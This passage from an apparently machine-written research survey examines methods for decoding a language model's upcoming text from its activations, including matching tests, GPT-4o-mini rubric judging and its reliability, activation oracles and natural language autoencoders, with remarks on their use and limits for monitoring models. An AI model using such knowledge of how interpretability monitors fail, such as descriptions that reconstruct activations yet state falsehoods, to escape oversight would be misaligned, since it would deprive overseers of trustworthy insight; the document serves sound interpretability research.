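
One can apply the same idea to finished text. In a matching test, a decoded text has to pick out its own reference from a set of candidates. With N decoded texts and N references, let s(i, j) be the similarity between decoded text i and reference j. The decoder succeeds on text i if

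s(i, i) > s(i, j) for every j ≠ i

and the share of successes can be compared with 1/N, the rate for random guessing. The grids from AI Safety Camp, in which good predictions would have produced a bright diagonal, showed this comparison as a picture.

Because only the ranking counts, a vague text gains little from being moderately similar to every reference, and the scale of the embedding model's similarity scores matters less. Running the same test on regenerated text shows how often Llama's own second attempt is matched to the right reference.

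The choice of candidates determines what a success means. If they come from different essays, the right general subject is often enough to identify the original, and sometimes the right type of text is enough. Two of the five printed examples would probably be matched correctly without having the right subject. The continuation with blanks for year, place and field would probably be matched to the poetry conference, since no other original reports on a conference. The conclusion about nothingness would probably be matched to the conclusion about meritocracy.

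Candidates from the same document make a harder test. All the paragraphs of an essay on migraine concern migraine, so the decoded text must indicate whether the next one covers causes, triggers or closing advice. The Llama data set would suit this test. Its essays have about ten paragraphs each, so chance would be around 10%. But many of these "paragraphs" are headings, so the candidates should have similar lengths. It would also help to include the paragraph just before the break. If the decoded text resembles that paragraph more than the next one, the decoder has probably recovered what Llama just wrote.

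The opening token can make even this test too easy. Usually only one paragraph in an essay begins with "In conclusion", so a decoder that recovered only "In" might complete the phrase and pick the right candidate. Cheat-1 should therefore be scored on the same test, preferably with the opening words removed from all texts.

Two studies from 2026 use related controls, though neither predicts upcoming paragraphs. *Reading Between the Dots* decodes lists of likely words from a model's activations while the model writes meaningless filler, and a second model infers the hidden answer from each list. As a control, the paper swaps the lists between examples of the same task but keeps the original answers. If the second model still found the right answers, it would have to be guessing them from the type of task. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* keeps the list of candidate phrases fixed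 and swaps the activation, to see whether the ranking of the phrases changes.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* compares the likelihoods of two candidate answers. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the correct answer and subtracts the total for the answer that would be correct for an altered chart. Scoring complete answers avoids relying on only the first token of a long number. For upcoming paragraphs, the second candidate could be another paragraph of the same essay.

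Decoded text can match its reference and still be inaccurate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar point about methods that describe an activation in words and check the description by rebuilding the activation from it. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. The same applies to paragraphs. The autoencoder map's text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne would be easy to match to its reference among the five originals, although the reference describes a conference in Toronto in 2015.

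## Scoring decoded text with a language model as judge

The autoencoder map's text about a poetry conference in Cologne has the right topic but almost no correct facts. Cosine similarity combines topic and factual accuracy into one number, so the two decoders' average scores don't show what each does well, or that the map's paragraphs are harder to read. Pochinkov and colleagues also had a language model grade several aspects of the decoded texts separately. According to the forum account, none of the measures is complete, but this grading works best.

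### The rubric

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in July 2024. It compared each decoded text with its reference using a rubric, which lists the possible scores and describes what earns each one. The rubric covers nine aspects, including structure, terminology and tone, but the paper concentrates on four. "Entities" are named things such as people, places and organisations.

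| Score | Coherence | Subject | Entities | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | – | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |
| 0 | Incoherent | Unrelated | Unrelated | Completely different |
| 1 | Repetitive or badly formatted | Vaguely similar field (biology and physics) | Same type, such as two cities | Basic details without specifics |
| 2 | Minor errors | Related domain (history and archaeology) | Similar category, such as related countries | Some supporting facts |
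| 3 | Flawless | Same subject (ancient Mayans) | Some identical | Precise or technical details |
| 4 | – | Identical focus (ancient Mayan architecture) | Almost all identical | – |

For each aspect, GPT-4o-mini wrote a brief reason, named the level that applied, and then gave the number. Pochinkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which this order made rubric scores more reliable. That result may not hold for every judge and task. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), agreement with human ratings was higher when the judge gave its score before its explanation.

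A score of −1 applies when, for example, both texts are bare headings with no details. These scores should be left out of averages, because a −1 would count as worse than a complete mismatch. The paper avoids this problem by reporting the share of texts at or above a given score, but a −1 still counts as a failure unless the experimenters remove the pair. Many "paragraphs" in the data set are headings, so this may lower the detail scores of every method, including regeneration.

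### Results by threshold

The map finds the topic more often than the continuation decoder, but its text is poorly written. The continuation decoder produces well-written text and sometimes recovers specifics. In the table below, percentages with a decimal come from the forum account and the others from the paper. A dash means neither source gives the figure in its text.

| Minimum score | Map | Continuation | Cheat-5 | Cheat-10 | Blank | Regeneration |
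|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 (vaguely similar field) | 83.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% | 84.0% | 5.0% | 99.0% |
| Subject 2 (related domain) | 76% | 43% | 55.3% | 51% | 4% | 99% |
| Entities 1 (same type) | 57.1% | 29.7% | 44.4% | 75.5% | – | – |
| Entities 2 (similar category) | 19.7% | 6.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Details 1 (minimal) | 57% | 52% | 55% | – | – | – |
| Details 2 (moderate) | 3% | 15% | 17% | – | – | 79% |
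| Coherence 1 (partly coherent) | 72.2% | 96.7% | – | 98.9% | – | 98.3% |
| Coherence 2 (mostly coherent) | 1.9% | 53.0% | – | 50.2% | – | 81.2% |

A score of 2 requires only a related domain, so the map's 76% is not the share of cases in which it identifies the subject. For example, a judge could reasonably give a 2 to the continuation about sleep, whose reference is about migraine, because both texts offer health advice.

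At this level the map beats cheat-10 by 25 points, but the cheat-10 figure looks suspicious. Cheat-10 drops by about 33 points between a score of 1 and a score of 2, while no other method drops by more than about 10. It also scores below cheat-5, even though Llama is given five more tokens of the reference. Unlike cheat-5, cheat-10 leaves out paragraphs shorter than 20 tokens, but that hardly explains such a large drop at only one level. At a score of 1, the map and cheat-10 are about equal.

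The map scores between cheat-5 and cheat-10 on entities, but far below cheat-5 on moderate detail. The number of tokens the map is equivalent to therefore varies widely by aspect, which the headline figure of "5+ tokens" does not show.

The continuation decoder does better on moderate detail, with 15% against 3%, but this is only about a fifth of the rate for regeneration. Minimal detail is less informative, because the continuation decoder reaches it in 52% of cases but has a related subject in only 43%. At least 9% of its texts therefore share "details" with a reference that is at best in a vaguely similar field.

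The coherence scores suggest that transplanting an activation does little harm to Llama's prose, since the judge found the continuations mostly coherent about as often as the cheat-10 texts, which Llama writes without a transplant. The missing context probably explains most of the gap between the continuations and regeneration. The map's texts, which come from SONAR's decoder, were at least partly coherent only slightly more often than the cheat-1 texts (68.4%).

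After rounding, the two accounts give the same scores for the continuation decoder and the baselines. The map scored slightly higher in the forum account, with 78.3% for a related subject, 59.2% for minimal detail and 3.6% for moderate detail. Pochinkov and colleagues may have retrained the map or reported a different version of it. The paper also gives two figures for the map on minimal detail, 57% in one section and 52% in another. These differences don't change how the two decoders compare.

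The map's scores correlate moderately with the continuation decoder's, with a Kendall's τ of 0.43 (0.41 for the nonlinear map). Ignoring ties, this means that the two methods rank a random pair of paragraphs in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Their failures overlap only in part, but the forum account goes too far in treating the methods as fairly independent. Someone monitoring a model could run both decoders and put more trust in a subject that appears in both texts. The paper does not specify which score it ranked, so the correlation may not describe how well the methods find the subject.

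### Scoring the poetry conference by hand

The reference calls the Toronto event the CDI Poetry Conference and mentions over 200 participants and three named guests. The map's text calls its Cologne event the CDF International Conference on Poetry and adds a 35th anniversary. The continuation is the report with blanks in place of specifics. A human reader applying the rubric might give these scores:

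| Aspect | Map | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1: repeats itself ("poetry, poetry, and literature") | 2: reads well apart from the blanks |
| Subject | 3: a poetry conference | −1 to 2: a conference in an unnamed field |
| Entities | 1: a different city and conference | −1: none named |
| Details | 1: scholars meeting to discuss literature | 1: speakers and "lively discussions" |

The rubric doesn't settle whether the continuation's subject is a conference or the conference's field, so the subject score depends on how GPT-4o-mini interprets the rubric. If the subject is the conference, a 2 is defensible and the text passes the paper's threshold. If it is the field, there is nothing to compare and the score is −1. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* avoids this kind of ambiguity by predicting labels for story events instead of free text.

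Both texts get a 1 for details, although only the map's text mentions poetry. The continuation shares the phrase "lively discussions" with the reference, but this is a stock phrase in conference reports. Such phrases are probably how texts on the wrong subject reach the minimal level of detail.

The rubric also gives "CDF" an entity score of 1, the same as it would give any other conference name. But "CDF" shares two of its three letters with "CDI", which is unlikely to be chance, so the activations probably contained some trace of the conference's name. That trace may come from earlier text that mentioned the conference.

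These scores don't measure whether the decoded text is factually accurate. For example, Llama's reference text wrongly calls Margaret Atwood a Nobel laureate, and a perfect decoder would repeat the mistake.

### How far one can trust the judge

According to the forum account, its author adjusted the procedure until the scores mostly matched their own intuitions. This is a limited human check, since it was done by one person who knew which methods were being tested. Pochinkov and colleagues also say they used language models while developing the rubrics. The paper reports no comparison with independent human ratings and no second judge.

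GPT-4o-mini has done poorly in broader tests of such judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 models on three collections of answer pairs with known labels. Their main measure was Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively correct answer to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the label 67.6% of the time. Chance agreement was about 52%, so its κ was only 0.325, while the best judge's was 0.875. GPT-4o-mini may be far more reliable at judging whether two paragraphs share a subject than this result suggests, because recognising that both concern migraine is much easier than checking a proof.

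Repeated runs of the same judge can also disagree. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini score each of 58 answers 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between runs, was 0.58. That figure probably understates the judge's reliability on decoded paragraphs, which range from nonsense to close matches. Yagubyan chose good answers, with averages above 9, which left few real differences to detect. In a separate test where GPT-4o-mini picked the better of two answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of runs that differed from its majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8%.

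Errors that are random for single paragraphs can still distort a percentage. Let p be the true share of texts that deserve to pass a threshold, s the share of these that the judge passes, and f the share of the others that it passes by mistake. The observed share is

observed = s p + f (1 − p)

For a related subject, the blank baseline suggests that f is about 0.04, and regeneration suggests that s is about 0.99. With these values, the true share for the continuation decoder would be (0.43 − 0.04) / (0.99 − 0.04) ≈ 41%, and the map's would stay at 76%, so the map would still be well ahead. However, a judge that wrongly passed 3% of texts would produce the map's 3% for moderate detail even if the map never recovered any. The estimates of f and s both come from easy cases, and the judge's error rates may be higher for texts that are partly right.

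A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Such differences matter most for results of the form "x% scored at least 2". In the forum account's figures, lowering the threshold by one level raises the map's subject result only from 78.3% to 83.2%, but its detail result from 3.6% to 59.2%. A more lenient judge would therefore change the subject result little, but the detail result depends heavily on how GPT-4o-mini separates "minimal" from "moderate".

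RAND, a US research organisation, found that models grading with rubrics were off by 9 to 25 percentage points on average, which gives some idea of how much a judge's errors could shift the results. On a subject scale from 0 to 4, one level is 25 points. RAND's best grader still did at least as well as a small pilot group of people without expertise in the subject.

Scores for different aspects of a text may not be fully independent. Under the halo effect, a grader's overall impression influences every score. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found a similar tendency in language models, which gave similar scores on several aspects even when a text was objectively weaker on some. In the decoder experiments, the correlation (τ) between entity and subject scores was 0.61 for the map and 0.44 for the continuation decoder, and between coherence and detail scores it was 0.45 and 0.31. Some correlation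 is expected because a text on the right subject is more likely to name the right entities, and a garbled text will often fail on everything. A strong halo effect also could not easily produce the main pattern in these experiments, in which the map leads on subject and trails badly on coherence.

Length correlated with subject score, with a τ of 0.58 for the map and 0.39 for the continuation decoder. A judge that favours long texts could cause this, but Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges. Longer paragraphs may instead score higher because they have more content to match.

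The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also bias a judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated five possible scores so that each appeared equally often in every position. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first position. The printed rubric for decoded paragraphs always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so a judge biased towards the last position would inflate the results. Xu and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini.

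### What a sounder test would need

Human ratings of a sample of the same paragraphs would be the most useful addition. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked a judge that decided whether chatbot responses broke given rules. The judge agreed with the raters at κ = 0.71, and the raters agreed with each other at κ = 0.76, so a language model can come close to human consistency when the rules are clear. The sample need not be large, since Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to correct most of the error that recalibration can remove. Running the judge more often did not replace this step, because it made a biased score more stable but no more accurate.

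For decoded paragraphs, the sample should contain many borderline cases, such as related but different subjects, since most disagreements will probably occur there. It should also include text from every method. If GPT-4o-mini judges fluent continuations more leniently than people do, but not the map's clumsy text, applying the same correction to all methods would leave the comparison biased.

A second judge would show whether the results depend on GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 tasks. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports higher agreement among four judges from OpenAI and Google, whose scores for 250 responses had a Krippendorff's α of 0.867 (a measure of agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement). Judges that agree can still be wrong. The subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*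 (2026) describes its two kinds of automated judge as "wrong in the same places". That study also has its language models judge one criterion at a time. In Sunkavalli's tests, using a separate request for each aspect halved the halo effect.

The judge should not know which method produced a text, or which text is the reference. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), about judges that decide whether two records describe the same thing, warns that a prompt revealing the expected answer may pull scores towards it. The order of the texts should vary too. The outline rubric by Pochinkov and colleagues calls the decoded version "Outline 2", which suggests that the reference always came first. For *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), a judge compared continuations of web text in both orders and chose the one shown first 58.1% of the time. The experimenters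 counted a win only if the judge chose the same text in both orders. With rubric scores, one can average the two orders and report how often they differ.

Finally, the judge should score mismatched pairs, each combining a decoded text with the reference for a different paragraph. If 52% of continuations share minimal detail with their own reference and 40% (an invented figure) share it with a random one, only the 12-point difference is evidence that the decoder recovered details of the particular paragraph. Stock phrases such as "lively discussions" could make the real figure high. Taking the mismatched references from the same essay would make the control harder, as in a matching test.

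The blank baseline is a poor substitute for a mismatched text, because only the mismatched text keeps the decoder's usual style and most common topics. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) introduces the mismatch one step earlier, in a system that reconstructs sentences from brain recordings using a language model. The paper shuffles the vectors predicted from the recordings before the system turns them into sentences, so any remaining success cannot come from the right recording. For the autoencoder map, this would mean giving SONAR's decoder the vector predicted for another paragraph.

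## Training a language model to describe activations

The continuation decoder and the autoencoder map both produce a passage that one can compare with the model's actual next paragraph. In a third family of methods, researchers instead train a language model to take an activation as part of its input and either answer a question about it or describe it freely. The resulting descriptions sometimes mention text that the model that produced the activation has yet to write, but their use as predictions is limited because most of the training concerned text that model had already read.

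### Answering questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They used artificial conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as acting like a pirate. They saved activations from part of each conversation and trained a language model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", with the correct answers taken from the instruction.

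*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reprints one of the training examples. A user asks the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, the assistant agrees, and the user asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The training answer is that the assistant engages the user with paradoxes about quantum mechanics. This describes a reply the assistant hasn't written yet, but one that can be predicted from the user's first message.

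Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a broader mixture of about a million examples. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model whose activations it reads, with additional trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the experimenter adds each saved vector v_i to the state h_i at its placeholder:

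h′_i = h_i + |h_i| · v_i / |v_i|

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the state already there. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the state at this layer instead of adding to it, the states at the placeholders grew up to 100,000 times longer during training.

Of the million examples, 64,000 come from LatentQA and 336,000 are yes/no questions, such as questions about a sentence's sentiment. The other 600,000 train the oracle to write out nearby text, half of them the tokens before the activation and half the tokens after it. The oracle writes up to 50 tokens according to the appendix (the main text gives 20). About 30% of the examples therefore train the oracle to predict upcoming text.

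However, that text comes from web pages and logged chats, so the oracle learns what came next in an existing document, which may differ from what the model would have written. The version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained only on preceding tokens. The paper's main evaluations test whether the oracle can identify concealed words, facts learned in fine-tuning and categories of text, but not how well it predicts what the model will write next.

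*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a method that lets one model read the activations of several others. The reading model first learns to reproduce the text up to the position of the activation, then learns to answer questions about that text. Neither stage trains it to predict text after that position.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

To train an oracle on questions, researchers must already know the answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) removes this requirement by checking a description against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. Each NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The describer (in the paper, the activation verbalizer) turns an activation into words, and the rebuilder (the activation reconstructor) turns the words back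 into an activation:

1. Run the target model on a text, save the activation h at one position after layer ℓ, and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply h by a constant and insert it into a fixed prompt for the describer, in place of one token's starting vector.
3. Let the describer write a description z at temperature 1, usually four or five short snippets.
4. Give z to the rebuilder, which has only the first ℓ layers of the target model.
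5. Apply a learned linear map, with a constant, to the rebuilder's state at its last token. The result ĥ is an estimate of h.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, averaged over activations and descriptions:

loss = E |h − ĥ|²

The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and h as the target. The describer can't learn this way, because the error signal doesn't pass back through randomly sampled words. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward:

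r(z) = −|h − ĥ(z)|²

For the open models, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the training algorithm compares their rewards. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the algorithm makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and keeps the likelihood of the two with average error roughly the same.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies of the target model, the describer wrote nonsense. They therefore added a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of the text up to that point. They then trained the describer to produce the summary from the activation, and the rebuilder to do the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged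 the describer from drifting too far from its earlier style.

For these summaries, Opus was instructed to give the features a language model would use to predict the next tokens. In one example, a passage on Korean history breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the dynasty's name must now be completed, and that the coming account of a cabinet meeting will probably include dialogue. Opus saw only the text before the cut, so the describer learned to make forecasts from another model's guesses.

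Reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same quantity as the R² of the autoencoder map:

FVE = 1 − E |h − ĥ|² / E |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the procedure on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and published the settings of their basic version:

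| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation | One position, layer 24 |
| Warm start | 5 positions in each of 100,000 web documents |
| Summaries | Two or three features each, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 iterations |
| Each iteration | 256 activations, 8 descriptions of each |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.01 |
| Maximum length of context and description | 300 and 150 tokens |

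With these settings, the reinforcement learning stage uses about a million descriptions. Training takes more compute for larger models. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The describer is as large as the target model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation. In roughly the same time, the target model could write the next 500 tokens of its text, which is several paragraphs. Using an NLA to predict upcoming text therefore saves no compute, and is useful only if the descriptions contain something the finished text leaves out.

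In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a similar method for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. It differs mainly in its warm start, which combined LatentQA questions with predicting the tokens around an activation.

### Training text before and after the activation

| Method | What it learned to write | Where that text lies |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Answers about the assistant's instructions | Before, though an instruction may concern the next reply |
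| Activation Oracles, open models | Answers, yes/no labels and nearby tokens | Before, except for half of the nearby-token examples |
| Activation Oracles, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Answers, yes/no labels and nearby tokens | Before |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | The text so far, and answers about it | Before |
| Chalnev's warm start | Answers and nearby tokens | Both |
| NLA warm start | Summaries aimed at predicting the next token | Before |
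| NLA reinforcement learning | Any text that helps rebuild the activation | No target text |

Most of these training targets repeat or describe text the model had already processed. The exceptions are short stretches of existing documents and chats and, for the NLAs, predictions that another model made from the preceding text. We therefore can't treat the output as a prediction of the next paragraph. If a description mentions migraine, the text has most likely mentioned it already. An NLA's describer may still report upcoming content when the activation contains it, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it distinguishes that content from earlier text.

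Models trained to reproduce preceding text can also keep doing so after they are trained on another task. As a comparison for their NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to reproduce up to 50 preceding tokens, then trained them to answer questions. On one test, the models trained on two or three million reproduction examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

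### What descriptions have revealed about upcoming text

In the best-known result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and described the activation at the line break. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit", and all five snippets of the description mention a rabbit.

The description also quotes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that doesn't exist, and it gives "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, although the line ends in "grab it". From the description alone, a reader couldn't tell whether "rabbit" was already in the text or still to come. The word is also easy to guess from a carrot and the sound of "grab it".

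Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether this content affects the output. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the scaled difference to the model's state at the line break. When the difference was scaled up enough, "rabbit" disappeared as the last word, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have just made that word more likely everywhere.

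Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the right language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This is evidence that descriptions can predict the language of upcoming text, but not evidence that they can predict its content.

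In one example, the answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the experimenters had rigged a calculation tool to return 492. Opus reported 491, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. This check matters because a describer could recover only the problem from the activation and solve it itself.

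Another example tested a choice that Opus had not yet made. A user asked for an odd number, while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones. The descriptions indicated that Opus was still considering both odd and even numbers.

Chalnev found that when the describer was given the activation just after an expression such as "4 * 7 =", its output usually contained numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. On problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe at the same position identified the first digit of the answer every time. The activation therefore contained at least part of the upcoming text, but the describer's output omitted it.

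Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations identify the method behind its answer. Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and a judge decided whether a description of its activations just before the answer named a technique it could plausibly have used. This score rose early in training and then fell. It measures reasoning that the model did not write down, and a description could pass without containing the answer.

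### What the scores leave out

The reconstruction score rises with anything that helps the rebuilder, including text copied from the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a rebuilder on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA they compared it with, which read activations from 12 positions, reached about 0.8. A description could therefore score well by repeating recent words, even if it contained nothing about the upcoming text.

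After the first 100 training iterations, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less informative about mathematical methods and about the period when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the rebuilder may have replaced details useful to a human reader.

False claims are also common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text and found that broad themes were right more often than specific details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify the false claims in a particular description. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

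Question answering gives a clearer score because each question has a known answer, but the question itself provides a cue. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian may give a plausible answer without finding anything relevant in the activation. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10%. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess because they never learned to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports answers that are too vague to be proved wrong, or confidently false when the question requires detail. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers text from the activation and answers from that text.

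*Universal Activation Verbalizer* scores answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. For activations from Qwen3-4B, its method averaged a BERTScore of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for LatentQA and 0.23 for an Activation Oracle. All these answers were about text the model had already read.

Counting only shared names and numbers would be stricter, since stock phrases would no longer raise the score, but it would give no credit for getting the structure right. In one of Chalnev's examples, Alice gives apples to Bob, and the description has Sarah giving away marbles. The description correctly has a girl or woman giving away countable objects, but it shares no name with the original. Using the score to measure prediction would also require excluding names that appear in both the earlier and the upcoming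 text, since matching them would otherwise raise the score.

Finally, one can test whether a description is specific to its activation. Chalnev wrote descriptions for 1,000 activations, rebuilt a vector from each description, and checked which of the 1,000 originals was closest. The correct original was the closest 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Random guessing would pick the correct one 0.1% of the time.

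Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that the cycle works and does not show that the descriptions are good. The rebuilder was trained together with the describer, so it can learn which activations lead to stories about Sarah and her marbles. This test compares an activation with its own reconstruction and does not use the upcoming text, whereas the matching tests for decoded paragraphs compare the output with what the model wrote.

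### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that an explanation can identify an activation without describing it correctly. They compare the reconstruction test with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the researchers' explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed as predicted. In an NLA, by contrast, the model that checks the explanation is trained together with the model that writes it.

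Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on one published NLA. The rebuilder turned competing descriptions into vectors, and the test selected the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It selected the NLA's own description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. It did so in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions of the same description edited to contain one false claim, where chance is 50%.

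With a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is consistent with chance. The test also treats the NLA's own description as true, but these descriptions often contain false claims, so both versions may be partly false, which weakens the comparison. The comparison still supports the objection that an NLA that identifies activations perfectly may be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular statement is correct.

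Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt, inspecting training data, or editing a description and observing the effect on the output. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an edit shows a causal connection, but doubt that it confirms the description's wording. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" led Opus to give more odd numbers, but the added vector may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt, in which case the result wouldn't show that the model had held a belief about rewards.

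This objection is easier to answer for claims about upcoming text than for claims about beliefs, which no one can observe directly. Researchers can let the model continue and check whether it writes what the description predicted. If it does, they still need to compare the description with a text-only predictor, because the describer may have recovered the earlier text from the activations and inferred the continuation from that.

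### Improvements since the first versions

Training on text that the model itself generated makes the training data more relevant to prediction. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, this change modestly reduced false and vague answers. A forum post on the same work describes the new oracles as marginally more capable but considerably easier to use. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also aims to reduce invented details. Its method first generates text from the activation without any question as input, so the question can't suggest an answer at that stage.

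An existing NLA may work on a new model without retraining. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model, with little loss in FVE.

Bazzani and Mossing gave their describer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a learned summary of the states at earlier positions. The summary addresses the main weakness of decoders that read only a paragraph break. In their tests, however, the earlier positions clearly helped only with estimating the dates of books.

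They also rewarded accuracy in the last 50 iterations. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each description with the preceding text and with four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens, giving equal weight to claims about the preceding text and claims about the continuations. Upcoming text therefore influenced the NLA's training, but only briefly. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

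The short version substantially increased the share of correct claims about the preceding text. In the final evaluation, the judge put claims about expected continuations in a separate category and did not grade them, so the improvement may not extend to predictions.

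## Whether activations reveal more than the preceding text

An essay that has discussed migraine for six paragraphs will probably discuss it in the seventh. A decoder that recovers only this topic from the activations may predict the seventh paragraph well, but anyone who had read the first six could do the same without the activations.

### Why activations cannot hold more information than the text

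Let X be everything the model has read, including its instructions and its own output so far. Let A be an activation it computes from X, and let Y be the text it writes next. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. A model with fixed weights computes A from X and nothing else, so adding A to X tells us nothing new:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; X | A) ≥ I(Y; A)

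The term I(Y; X | A) is the additional information that the preceding text X provides about the upcoming text Y once we know the activation A, and it can't be negative. An activation therefore never contains more information about the upcoming text than the preceding text does.

The inequality applies only if X includes all the text the model received. A predictor given a conversation but not the hidden instructions above it may lack information that the activations contain. The inequality also assumes a single model with known weights.

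Mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract an answer. The words "The product of 37 and 48 is" determine the next number, 1,776, but a linear map from a general text embedding is unlikely to work out the product. If the model has already multiplied the numbers, a linear map may be able to read the digits from its activations, as Chalnev's probe did with first digits. We can define the information accessible to a limited set V of decoders as

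gain_V(A) = L(no input) − L_V(A)

where L_V(A) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V achieves from A. If V contains only linear maps, the gain from activations can exceed the gain from text. If V contains every possible function, it cannot. When activations beat text in an experiment, the result therefore depends on which decoders the experimenters allowed and how they represented the text.

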